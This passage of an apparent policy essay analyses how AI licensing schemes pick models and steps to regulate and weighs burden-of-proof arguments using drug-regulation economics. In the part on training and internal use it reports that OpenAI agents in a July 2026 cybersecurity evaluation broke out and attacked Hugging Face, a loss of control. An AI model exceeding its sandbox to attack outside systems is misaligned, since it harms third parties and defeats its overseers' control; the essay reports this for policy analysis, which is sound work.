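The capability threshold that Altman preferred is hard to set because nobody knows whether a model has a dangerous capability until somebody tests it. A law that covers only dangerous models therefore still needs a way to decide which models to test. Anderljung and colleagues avoided this problem by covering models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, and they advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might have them.

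That suggests using the two triggers in sequence. Developers would have to test every model above a fairly low compute threshold, and the test results would determine which of those models need a license. Including some safe models would do little harm, since their developers would have to pay for tests but not wait for permission. The threshold would still miss some capable models, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of the large model's ability with far less computation.

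Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer can watch loss fall during training, so a limit based on it could apply before the model was finished. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common loss limits and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. This would be a voluntary version of the reversed burden, because development would wait on evidence. But as Kaplan notes, loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could differ a good deal in what they can do.

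Company size is easier to measure. The July FRONTIER Act would have placed some duties on anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and more duties based on company size. A "large" developer was one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds were $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. An earlier draft from the same sponsors applied the $50 million revenue test even to the lowest tier, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF.

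These tests mostly measure whether a developer can afford the paperwork. Because the July version required both revenue and spending to reach a higher tier, a laboratory that raised billions from investors but sold nothing would have stayed in the lowest tier, whatever it built. It would have had to publish a report on a new model when deploying it and tell the government about serious incidents, but no outside auditor would have examined its safety program.

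The last kind of trigger is use, which China has applied since its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

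This filing is in effect a license, because companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they open a chatbot to the public. If the evidence is unclear, the decision goes against the provider. Formally, the requirement is only to file, and the older rules that Article 17 refers to allow ten working days after launch to do so. Baidu waited for acceptance before it opened Ernie Bot to the public on August 31, 2023, and by the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services.

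China's system also has the numerical pass marks that the American proposals of 2023 lacked. Under technical guidance from February 2024, providers are to write at least 2,000 test questions, put at least 1,000 of them to the model and have people check the answers. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. But answers fail mainly because of their content, beginning with challenges to the political order. A regulator can count forbidden answers much more easily than establish that a model will not escape its developer's control.

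Whether a model must go through the process also depends little on how powerful it is. A modest chatbot for the Chinese public needs to, while a far more capable model that a company uses only internally does not.

### Training, internal use or release

Release is the obvious step to license. It resembles the sale of a drug, and it is when most people first encounter a model. Releasing an open-weight model is also hard to undo, since the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

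Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier AI. They gave several reasons for licensing development too. Someone may steal or leak a model before its release, so a developer with poor security can put the public at risk without deploying anything. Companies also test models on a small scale and use them internally before a wide release, which makes development and deployment hard to separate. And a company may sell what a model produces without ever releasing the model.

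The last two reasons looked fairly theoretical in 2023, but by 2026 they described ordinary practice. *Anthropic Risk Report* (TheZvi, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's August risk report covered a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that the company intended for internal use only. Charts Kaplan published in December include three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. A licensing requirement for public release would not have applied to any of the three while Anthropic kept them in-house.

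Licensing training is harder, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. If the reversed burden of proof were applied literally, a training license would become a ban, because before training there is always some doubt about how the model will turn out.

A workable training license would have to depend on the developer's precautions. Anderljung and colleagues proposed suitable standards, including a risk assessment before training, avoiding large jumps in capability between model generations, and using the best available methods of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). A regulator could also require good security against theft. The developer would then have to prove that it had taken the right precautions, which is a narrower claim than saying its model is safe.

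In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to an August report by METR, an independent evaluator. A rule that required permission only for public release would not have covered this incident, because the harm came from the evaluation.

The attack changed the debate in Congress. In September, ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders, calling such incidents "warning shots" (quoted in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). On the same day, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other organizations asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026).

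A license for internal use might not have covered the July attack. Regulators would want test results before they let a company use a model, and in July the test itself went wrong. A law that makes developers prove safety will also make them run more tests for dangerous abilities, and some of those tests are dangerous. So a scheme that covers internal use also needs rules for testing.

American drug law has dealt with a similar problem. A company can't show that a drug works in people without giving it to people, which may hurt them. It therefore has to file an application before human trials, which it may begin after thirty days unless the FDA puts them on hold. Selling the drug requires full approval. An AI law could work the same way. A developer would submit its containment plan before testing a model for hacking skills, and would need approval only for wider use.

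Even so, requiring a license for an activity may not prevent harm from it. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, and a regulator who reviewed the arrangement in advance might have accepted it. The July attack is good evidence that licensing only release leaves a gap, but much weaker evidence that a development license would have stopped the agents.

Licensing development would greatly slow research, including safety research, if a regulator had to approve every version of a model. Researchers train and test many versions that nobody outside the company will ever use. The regulator could instead license the developer's facilities and procedures once and require new permission only for unusually large training runs or unusually risky tests.

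The choice of models also limits what the choice of steps can achieve. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. It is unclear how he could be sure, since he also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. If he is right, a license that used that threshold would have missed the July agents even if it covered every step from training to release.

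### How the bills choose

In April 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three colleagues from both parties published a *Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks*. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or meant for fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity. A developer would have to notify the government during development and get a license before release. To get the license, the developer would have to prove that the model had adequate safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, the only risks reviewers would consider. Licenses would come in tiers, so a low-risk model might qualify for release with open weights while a riskier one could go only to vetted customers.

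Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 also set its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. That would have excluded GPT-4, the only model named in the senators' 2023 framework, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would run a testing program, and developers could not release a covered model without taking part and giving the department the information it requested. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

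The bill required the developer to take part in the department's testing, but it did not make a good result a condition of release. Even if the tests clearly showed that a model could help with biological weapons, that result alone would not have made release illegal. The department would have used what it learned to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

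Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to Trahan's office, the bill would create duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use". That power covers more steps than any release license, but the Secretary would first need to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind.

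A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have "the burden of justifying the order". If a model's safety were merely in doubt, the Secretary could therefore keep it off the market for a few weeks at most, after which the developer could release it.

The same bill contained a much stricter standard but did little to enforce it. Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a government-licensed private body, to assess whether their safeguards ensured that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". This is close to what Marcus asked for in 2023. But a developer would not need to pass this assessment before releasing the model. The verifier would have to refer a model to the Secretary only if it found an *imminent* catastrophic risk.

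Senate leaders were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Under terms Reuters reported in September, developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Since the government would have to judge a model unsafe before blocking it, a model whose safety was uncertain could probably still be released.

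Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is under current law. In his 2023 testimony, by contrast, Amodei asked for tests that a model would have to pass before release.

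By early December, Congress had three bills or drafts that would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and describes the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, as a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which would put into law what the Trump administration was already doing without a statute. Private verification organizations would take part in the testing. The approval requirement makes the MONITOR Act the clearest reversal of the burden of proof among the three. A deadline after which the government's silence counted as approval, like the one in the 1938 drug act, would undo much of that reversal.

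The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, covers more steps. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment, and models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

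Under the SAFE AI Act, whether unclear evidence would count against the developer or the government depends on which power the government used. Celeste Maloy of Utah, the Republican sponsor, said companies should "be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That puts the burden on the developer, at least if the standards require proof. The emergency power is for models that "pose a serious and immediate danger", which the government would presumably have to establish. It would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months, so until then doubt would mostly favor the developer.

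Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three. It still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would have no fixed test to pass, and the government would presumably have to make the case for blocking a model.

| Proposal | Trigger | Step it controls | Who loses if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures | Public services that could shape opinion | Public launch, by filing | The provider |
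| Romney and colleagues, 2024 | 10²⁶ operations, plus type of model | Release, by license | The developer, on four named threats |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Release, after taking part in tests | The public |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties by company size | Any step, by emergency order | The public, once a provisional order lapses |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Most advanced capabilities | Release, by government block | Probably the public |
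| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | Government power to block | Probably the public |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Internal use and release | The developer under the standards, probably the public under emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Release, by approval | The developer |

The MONITOR Act puts the burden of proof on the developer, but at a step that the July agents never reached. The July FRONTIER Act covered development and internal use, but OpenAI could have continued unless the Secretary found a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and a break-in at one software platform might not have qualified. OpenAI would still have had to report a loss of control if the model had used more than 10²⁶ operations. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering such a case because government evaluators would already be inside the company. Their power to stop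 the test would depend on whether running agents in an evaluation counts as deploying them.

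## The argument from unequal errors

Under most of the bills before Congress, a developer could release a model whose safety was still in doubt. The usual argument for requiring developers to prove safety first is that a regulator can mistakenly approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one. If approving a dangerous model does far more harm, a sensible regulator will accept refusing quite a few safe models to avoid approving a dangerous one.

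Set out in steps, the argument has three premises:

1. Releasing a dangerous model may cost far more than withholding a safe one.
2. There is a real chance that a new frontier model is dangerous.
3. Testing can change the estimate of that chance by enough to change the decision.

Therefore, a developer should have to wait for permission until the evidence is available. This argument uses ordinary expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. It does not assume that caution is good in itself, and it does not depend on the harm being irreversible or on planning for the worst case, which are separate arguments.

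### Deriving the limit

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let *B* be what society gains if a safe model comes out instead of staying on the shelf, and *L* what society loses, on balance, if a dangerous one comes out. Withholding the model counts as zero. Releasing it is then worth, on average,

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

Release beats withholding when this is more than zero, which happens when

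*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

Only the ratio of *L* to *B* matters, so nobody has to put a dollar figure on either. If the two are equal, the regulator should approve any model that is more likely safe than dangerous. If *L* is nine times *B*, the regulator should approve a model only if the probability that it is dangerous is below 10%. That limit falls to 1% when *L* is 99 times *B*, and to 0.1% when it is 999 times *B*.

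Medicine has long had the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains the version that the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed for doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. A nearly harmless treatment is worth giving on a slight suspicion, and a dangerous one only when the diagnosis is close to certain. According to the paper, doctors have not used the rule much, partly because its thresholds look implausibly far from their actual practice.

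*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the rule for AI models by comparing the harm from deploying an unsafe model with the harm from an unnecessary delay.

### A worked example

Suppose *B* is 1 and *L* is 99, so the limit is 1%. Before any testing, the regulator thinks a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. That is five times the limit, so its release should wait. Releasing such a model untested would, on average, gain 0.95 and lose 4.95, for a net loss of 4.

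Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The test catches 45 of the dangerous models and misses 5. It wrongly flags 95 safe models and passes the other 855. Of the 860 models that pass, 5 are dangerous, or about 0.6%. That is below the limit, so releasing a model that passes is right.

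If the test catches only 70% of dangerous models, 15 dangerous models pass along with the same 855 safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous after passing is then about 1.7%, which is still too high, so the regulator should refuse the model even though it passed. With these numbers, a test has to catch about 83% of dangerous models before a pass can justify release.

Next, keep the stakes and the tests the same but start from a 0.5% chance of danger.

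| Chance of danger before testing | Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance after a pass | Chance after a fail | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No test | – | – | Refuse |
| 5% | 90% | 0.6% | 32% | Release after a pass |
| 5% | 70% | 1.7% | 27% | Refuse either way |
| 0.5% | No test | – | – | Release |
| 0.5% | 90% | 0.06% | 4.3% | Release unless it fails |
| 0.5% | 70% | 0.17% | 3.4% | Release unless it fails |

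At 0.5%, the model is under the limit before testing, so the ordinary rule is correct and the government should have to produce evidence of danger. A failed test would be enough. Higher stakes can also reverse the default. If *L* were 399 instead of 99, the limit would drop to 0.25%, and the same model would have to wait. The right default therefore depends on the stakes and the prior (the probability before testing), and this conclusion doesn't require a special principle of caution.

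### When a test is worth requiring

Because tests take time and money, *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives doctors two thresholds instead of one. A doctor should withhold treatment if the disease is very unlikely, treat without further tests if it is very likely, and test only if the probability falls between the two thresholds.

AI models can be sorted the same way. Suppose the 90% test, including the wait for its results, costs a tenth of what a safe model is worth. With the other numbers as before, the regulator should allow a model's release without the test if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 0.2%. Between about 0.2% and 7%, the regulator should require the test. Above that, it should refuse the model without testing it, because the expected benefit of testing would be less than its cost.

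The 1% limit falls inside the range where testing is worthwhile. The regulator should demand a test at both 0.5% and 5%, but if the results are inconclusive, it should allow release at 0.5% and block it at 5%. Compulsory testing is therefore easier to justify than licensing, which also blocks release when the developer's evidence is inconclusive. Someone who thinks frontier models are probably safe could consistently support compulsory testing and oppose licensing. Even compulsory testing needs a power to stop models that fail, which Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill did not include.

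### Delay costs lives too

Critics of licensing reply that a false refusal also does harm. An unreleased model can't help anyone find a drug, and, as Amodei acknowledged in his testimony, some of a model's faults may appear only when many people use it.

All of this belongs in *B*. If *B* were 10 instead of 1, the limit would be about 9%, and the model with a 5% chance of danger could be released untested. The objection therefore disputes the value of *B* and leaves the rule unchanged. Supporters of licensing can answer that most refusals are delays, so *B* should count only what people lose while they wait. They can also point out that releasing a model in stages, to a few users first, provides some of the knowledge at much less risk.

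Drug regulators have argued for half a century about how much harm delay can do. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman (1977) quotes an FDA lawyer who told him that "if thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market today". The drug's terrible harm ruled it out because the benefit was only that of a sedative. The FDA later approved thalidomide for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

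New drugs became much scarcer after the 1962 amendments required drug companies to prove that their drugs were effective. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) count 233 new chemical entities (compounds never marketed before) in the United States from 1957 to 1961 and 76 from 1967 to 1971.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how much the amendments had reduced the number of new drugs. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted a model in which the number of new drugs followed demand, then used it to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments. He attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), he estimated that they had cut new compounds from 41 a year to 16.

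Peltzman thought few of the missing drugs were the useless ones the law was meant to block. New drugs kept their sales about as well before 1962 as they did afterward, which suggested that doctors had not been prescribing many ineffective drugs and then stopping. Seidman reports Peltzman's estimate that consumers saved roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $300 million to $400 million from the reduced flow of drugs and information, and about $50 million more from weaker competition. The net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

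Peltzman's treatment of safety was shakier. He compared the cost of an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the cost of delaying major advances. Seidman calls the result "highly speculative" because nobody knew how many disasters the amendments would prevent or how to put a dollar value on a death. Peltzman still concluded that losses from ineffective drugs and from unsafe drugs rushed to market had been "trivial" next to the gains from innovation.

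Grabowski and colleagues objected that Peltzman had no grounds for blaming the whole shortfall on regulation. Researchers might have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Toxicology had improved, and companies might have run more and costlier safety tests whatever the law required. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that this fear alone would have reduced the number of adventurous drugs even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

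Britain offered a partial check, because it did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. New drugs became scarcer there too, which counts against Peltzman. But many of Britain's new drugs came from American companies, so the American law may have caused some of the British decline, and Peltzman had found that American introductions fell 54 percent relative to British ones. Grabowski and colleagues also reran a model by another economist, Martin Baily, that tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of dwindling research opportunities. With five more years of data, the effect of regulation remained strong and the other effect nearly disappeared. They thought neither Peltzman's method nor Baily's was fully satisfactory.

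The amendments probably deprived Americans of many useful drugs, though fewer than 25 a year. This is a serious warning for AI licensing about false refusals. They are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients a drug would have saved if it had existed. Peltzman's conclusion about false approvals applies less well to AI. It depended on disasters being rare and limited in size, and a drug mostly harms the people who take it, or their children. The case for licensing AI rests on the risk that models could hurt very large numbers of people who never used them.

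### One standard does not suit every case

A regulator that weighed the two errors would not hold every product to the same standard. In drug trials, the usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that chance should be to minimize the expected harm from both errors. For pancreatic cancer, which has no good treatment, it was 23.9% to 27.8%, roughly ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, which means the usual standard is too lax for that disease.

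An earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), shows where the difference comes from. It scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using American data on deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The average harm from medical treatment, which represented the harm of approving a bad drug, scored 0.07. With disease severity as *B* and treatment harm as *L*, the rule would have a regulator approve a drug for pancreatic cancer unless it was more than 91% likely to be useless. For prostate cancer, the limit would be about 42%.

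The best trial size also varied, because it is better to decide on less evidence when waiting is deadly. Montazerhodjat and Lo counted the harm to patients who wait while a trial runs, and found that a pancreatic cancer trial should have 1,027 patients in each group and a prostate cancer trial 2,414.

Two features of the study limit its usefulness to AI regulators. It assigns every drug the same value for harm, 0.07, so it can't account for a drug that might turn out to be another thalidomide. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs in trials work. If 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the acceptable chance of approving a useless one would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. Estimates of how likely a frontier model is to be dangerous differ by far more than ten percentage points.

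Still, the main result should hold for AI. Offering a model to a few hospitals under supervision and publishing its parameters for anyone to download have different values of *B* and *L*, so a single pass mark would be wrong for at least one of them. The tiered licenses in Romney's 2024 framework at least allowed for this difference.

### If a rival releases the same thing

Refusing a model achieves little if another company soon releases one just as capable and dangerous. This is probably the most common practical objection to licensing. But if a rival's model would cause 90% of the harm anyway, it would usually provide 90% of the benefit too, so *B* and *L* shrink by the same proportion and the limit stays at 1%. The value of deciding correctly also shrinks, so an expensive test may no longer be worth its cost.

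The limit rises only if the rival would replace a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. Suppose 90% of the harm would happen anyway but only half of the benefit, perhaps because the rival is abroad and serves other customers. Then *B* falls to 0.5, *L* falls to 9.9, and the limit rises to about 4.8%. The model that passed the weaker test, with its 1.7% chance of danger, could now be released. If the rival is so careless that its model would do more harm than the refused one, refusing makes matters worse whatever the probability of danger.

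Similarly, some people waiting for a medicine to be approved turn to remedies outside the FDA's control. Mulligan argues that any assessment of the agency's delays must include the harm these remedies do. He found that faster approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits.

A license that binds every developer in a country answers much of the objection at home, because the regulator would refuse the rival's model too. The objection is harder to answer when the rival is foreign. Its strength then depends on how far behind the rival is, because a lead of a week, rather than a year, would leave everyone else almost no time to prepare.

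### Whether tests can change the estimate

The worked example assumed a test with known error rates, but developers rarely know or publish these rates. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models known to have a dangerous capability, yet almost none report how often their tests detect that capability.

A pass is stronger evidence of safety when safe models are much more likely to pass than dangerous ones. For a pass to lower the chance of danger from 5% to below 1%, a safe model has to be at least 5.2 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. With the 90% test, a safe model is nine times as likely to pass, which is enough, but with the 70% test it is only three times as likely.

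Kaur gives a formula for how many prompts a simple test needs to distinguish a dangerous model from one that misbehaves half as often. In the worked example, the dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, and about 330 prompts without a harmful answer would be enough. If it does so once in 10,000 prompts, the test needs about 33,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100. Tests like these can therefore justify release where the dangerous behavior would be frequent, but they are mostly too small to rule out rare and catastrophic failures.

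Skilled testers who adapt to a model's answers can do much better than fixed prompts. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign that draws harmful behavior from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, the same error rates as the better test above. If a dangerous model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts, one such campaign is worth about 4,400 fixed prompts. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has shown that real campaigns achieve them.

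Some dangers also go untested because nobody thought of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. If a fifth of dangerous models are dangerous in a way the test does not cover, a test that catches 90% of the others catches only 72% of all dangerous models, which is too few to justify release in the worked example.

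If no available test is good enough, the rule would keep a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous off the market indefinitely. Its developer could still change the model, or offer it in a way that limits the harm it can do, and apply again.

### What if the numbers are guesses?

The remaining objection is that *B*, *L* and the prior are all made up, so the rule only expresses a hunch as arithmetic. The objection has some merit, but a regulator who refuses to write down any numbers still makes decisions that imply some. Releasing a model with a 5% chance of danger makes sense only if *L* is less than 19 times *B*, and anyone who approves the release can be asked whether they believe that.

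Montazerhodjat and Lo applied this to drug regulation by working out what disease each conventional trial would be ideal for. They found that a trial with a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug would be ideal for a disease that affects about 17,500 Americans and is milder than any of the 25 leading killers in their study. Probably no one would deliberately choose that standard for all drugs.

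A prior can also be based on evidence. The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine earlier knowledge with new trial results, treats the prior as information from before the study, and *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) endorses that framing. For AI, the obvious source is the record of past releases. Suppose companies had released 100 frontier models without a catastrophe. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate of catastrophe per release could still be as high as 3%, and it would take about 300 releases without one to lower that figure to 1%. New models are also more capable than the ones in the record. But none of this shows that the chance is 5%, and someone who says it is 0.5% can cite the same record.

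The greater difficulty is that reasonable guesses differ widely. If one expert thinks *L* is nine times *B* and another thinks it is 999 times, their limits are 10% and 0.1%. They would disagree about both models in the worked example before anyone ran a test. As of 2024, AI companies had not tried to settle such figures. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), companies that had set limits on what they would release defined them by what a model can do, not by how much risk it poses.

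*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) attempts the full calculation for cyberattacks. It separates the harm that hackers would do anyway from the harm that AI adds, then estimates how much of the added harm each way of releasing a model would allow. As of June 2026, the estimated harm from public access to the most advanced models exceeded the acceptable level, even with strong safeguards. Access for vetted customers could meet that level if independent audits showed that the safeguards worked. Only use inside the company was clearly below it. The paper presents its figures as illustrative and calls for better ones based on historical data. The Hugging Face break-in happened a month later and involved no public release.

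## Irreversible harm and decisions without probabilities

Comparing expected values treats permanent harm the same as reversible harm of equal size, and it requires a probability of danger. Two other arguments for licensing address these limits. The first is that if nobody can take a release back, the developer should wait until more is known. The second is that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, so regulators should plan for the worst.

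### What waiting is worth

Suppose a company wants to publish a model's parameters, and society would lose 1 unit of benefit if the company waited six months. There is a 10% chance that researchers would use those months to discover a danger that would have caused 50 units of harm. Waiting would then prevent 5 units of expected harm (10% of 50) and lose 1 unit of benefit, so the company should wait. The 5 units are an option value, meaning the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

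*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), introduced this idea for decisions about developing natural areas. The OECD defines the paper's term, quasi-option value, as "the value of information gained by delaying a decision" to do something irreversible.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that option value is always positive but can be smaller than the benefit of going ahead. If six months of use were worth 6 in the example, the company should publish at once. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that the fact that an action is irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

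Waiting can also be worthwhile for a model that a regulator would otherwise refuse. Suppose the model would bring a further benefit of 4 after the six months if it is safe. On today's evidence, publishing it would on average gain 1 now and 3.6 later (90% of 4) but lose 5, so the regulator should refuse. If waiting would settle whether the model is safe, the regulator could approve it only in that case and gain 3.6 on average, compared with nothing from a permanent refusal.

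The example also assumes that waiting would reveal any danger and that nothing could be done after publication. If six months of waiting exposed only one dangerous model in ten, waiting would be worth 0.5, which is less than the 1 lost by waiting. If the company could instead withdraw the model later and prevent 80% of the harm, waiting would save 10 rather than 50 if the model were dangerous, so it would be worth 1 and only break even. The argument is strongest for open-weight models. It is weaker for a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers and can switch off, although switching it off would not remove a weapon that someone had already built with its help.

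The case for waiting is also less secure when harm builds up gradually. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies a product that may turn out to be toxic, with damage proportional to total consumption over two periods. It compares two societies that face the same risk, but scientists in one will learn more before the second period. Better knowledge will let that society make its sacrifices later and more efficiently, which is a reason to consume more now, so it is not obvious that it should consume less in the meantime.

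Which reason is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. If *v* is the utility of consumption, risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. Prudence measures how much more people save when their future becomes riskier. For small risks, or when there are only two possible levels of damage, the prospect of learning justifies consuming less now only if *P* exceeds 2*A*. In the standard model with constant relative risk aversion γ, *A* is γ/*c* and *P* is (γ + 1)/*c*, where *c* is consumption, so the condition becomes γ < 1. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

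In a simulation with γ at 0.5, the prospect of learning cut early consumption from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 when exposure was irreversible. Irreversibility always adds a reason for caution in their model, but when γ is above 1, the other effect favors less caution and may outweigh it. So expecting to know more soon is not always a good reason to hold back now. This matters for AI when the harm comes from gradually depending on it. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning better fits a yes-or-no decision about publishing an AI model's parameters.

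### Learning in the laboratory or through use

Two economic models of AI regulation differ on whether people learn much by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favor slow adoption. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors that switched can't go back. The damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

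Each year without a disaster is mildly good news. If μ₀ is the initial probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then after *t* uneventful years the probability μ is given by

μ/(1 − μ) = μ₀/(1 − μ₀) × *e*^(−λ*t*)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ₀ is 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, so λ is 0.05. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch once its extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. They assume that half the sectors would be stuck, and that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output.

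Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows as it improves, and because most of its benefit lies in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of it. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

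These long delays depend partly on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which is strange for an AI model that people already want to use. With the smaller gap in growth, the new technology is only about 6% better after ten years, so waiting through the early years gives up little benefit.

The delay also differs from licensing because it ends when enough time has passed without a disaster, and no developer has to prove anything. Acemoglu and Lensman analyze taxes on using the technology and a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors adopt it freely and makes the others wait until a set date. They prove that some sandbox is always better than leaving the choice to firms, because firms bear only part of the harm they cause. Like IBM's 2023 proposal, the sandbox would regulate uses of AI instead of models.

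Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that the case for delay depends on how society learns. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They call this a reasonable simplification because people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and assumes instead that people discover harm only through use. If AI is harmful and a share *x* of the economy adopts it, people discover the harm with probability *x*, so they learn nothing by waiting if nobody adopts it.

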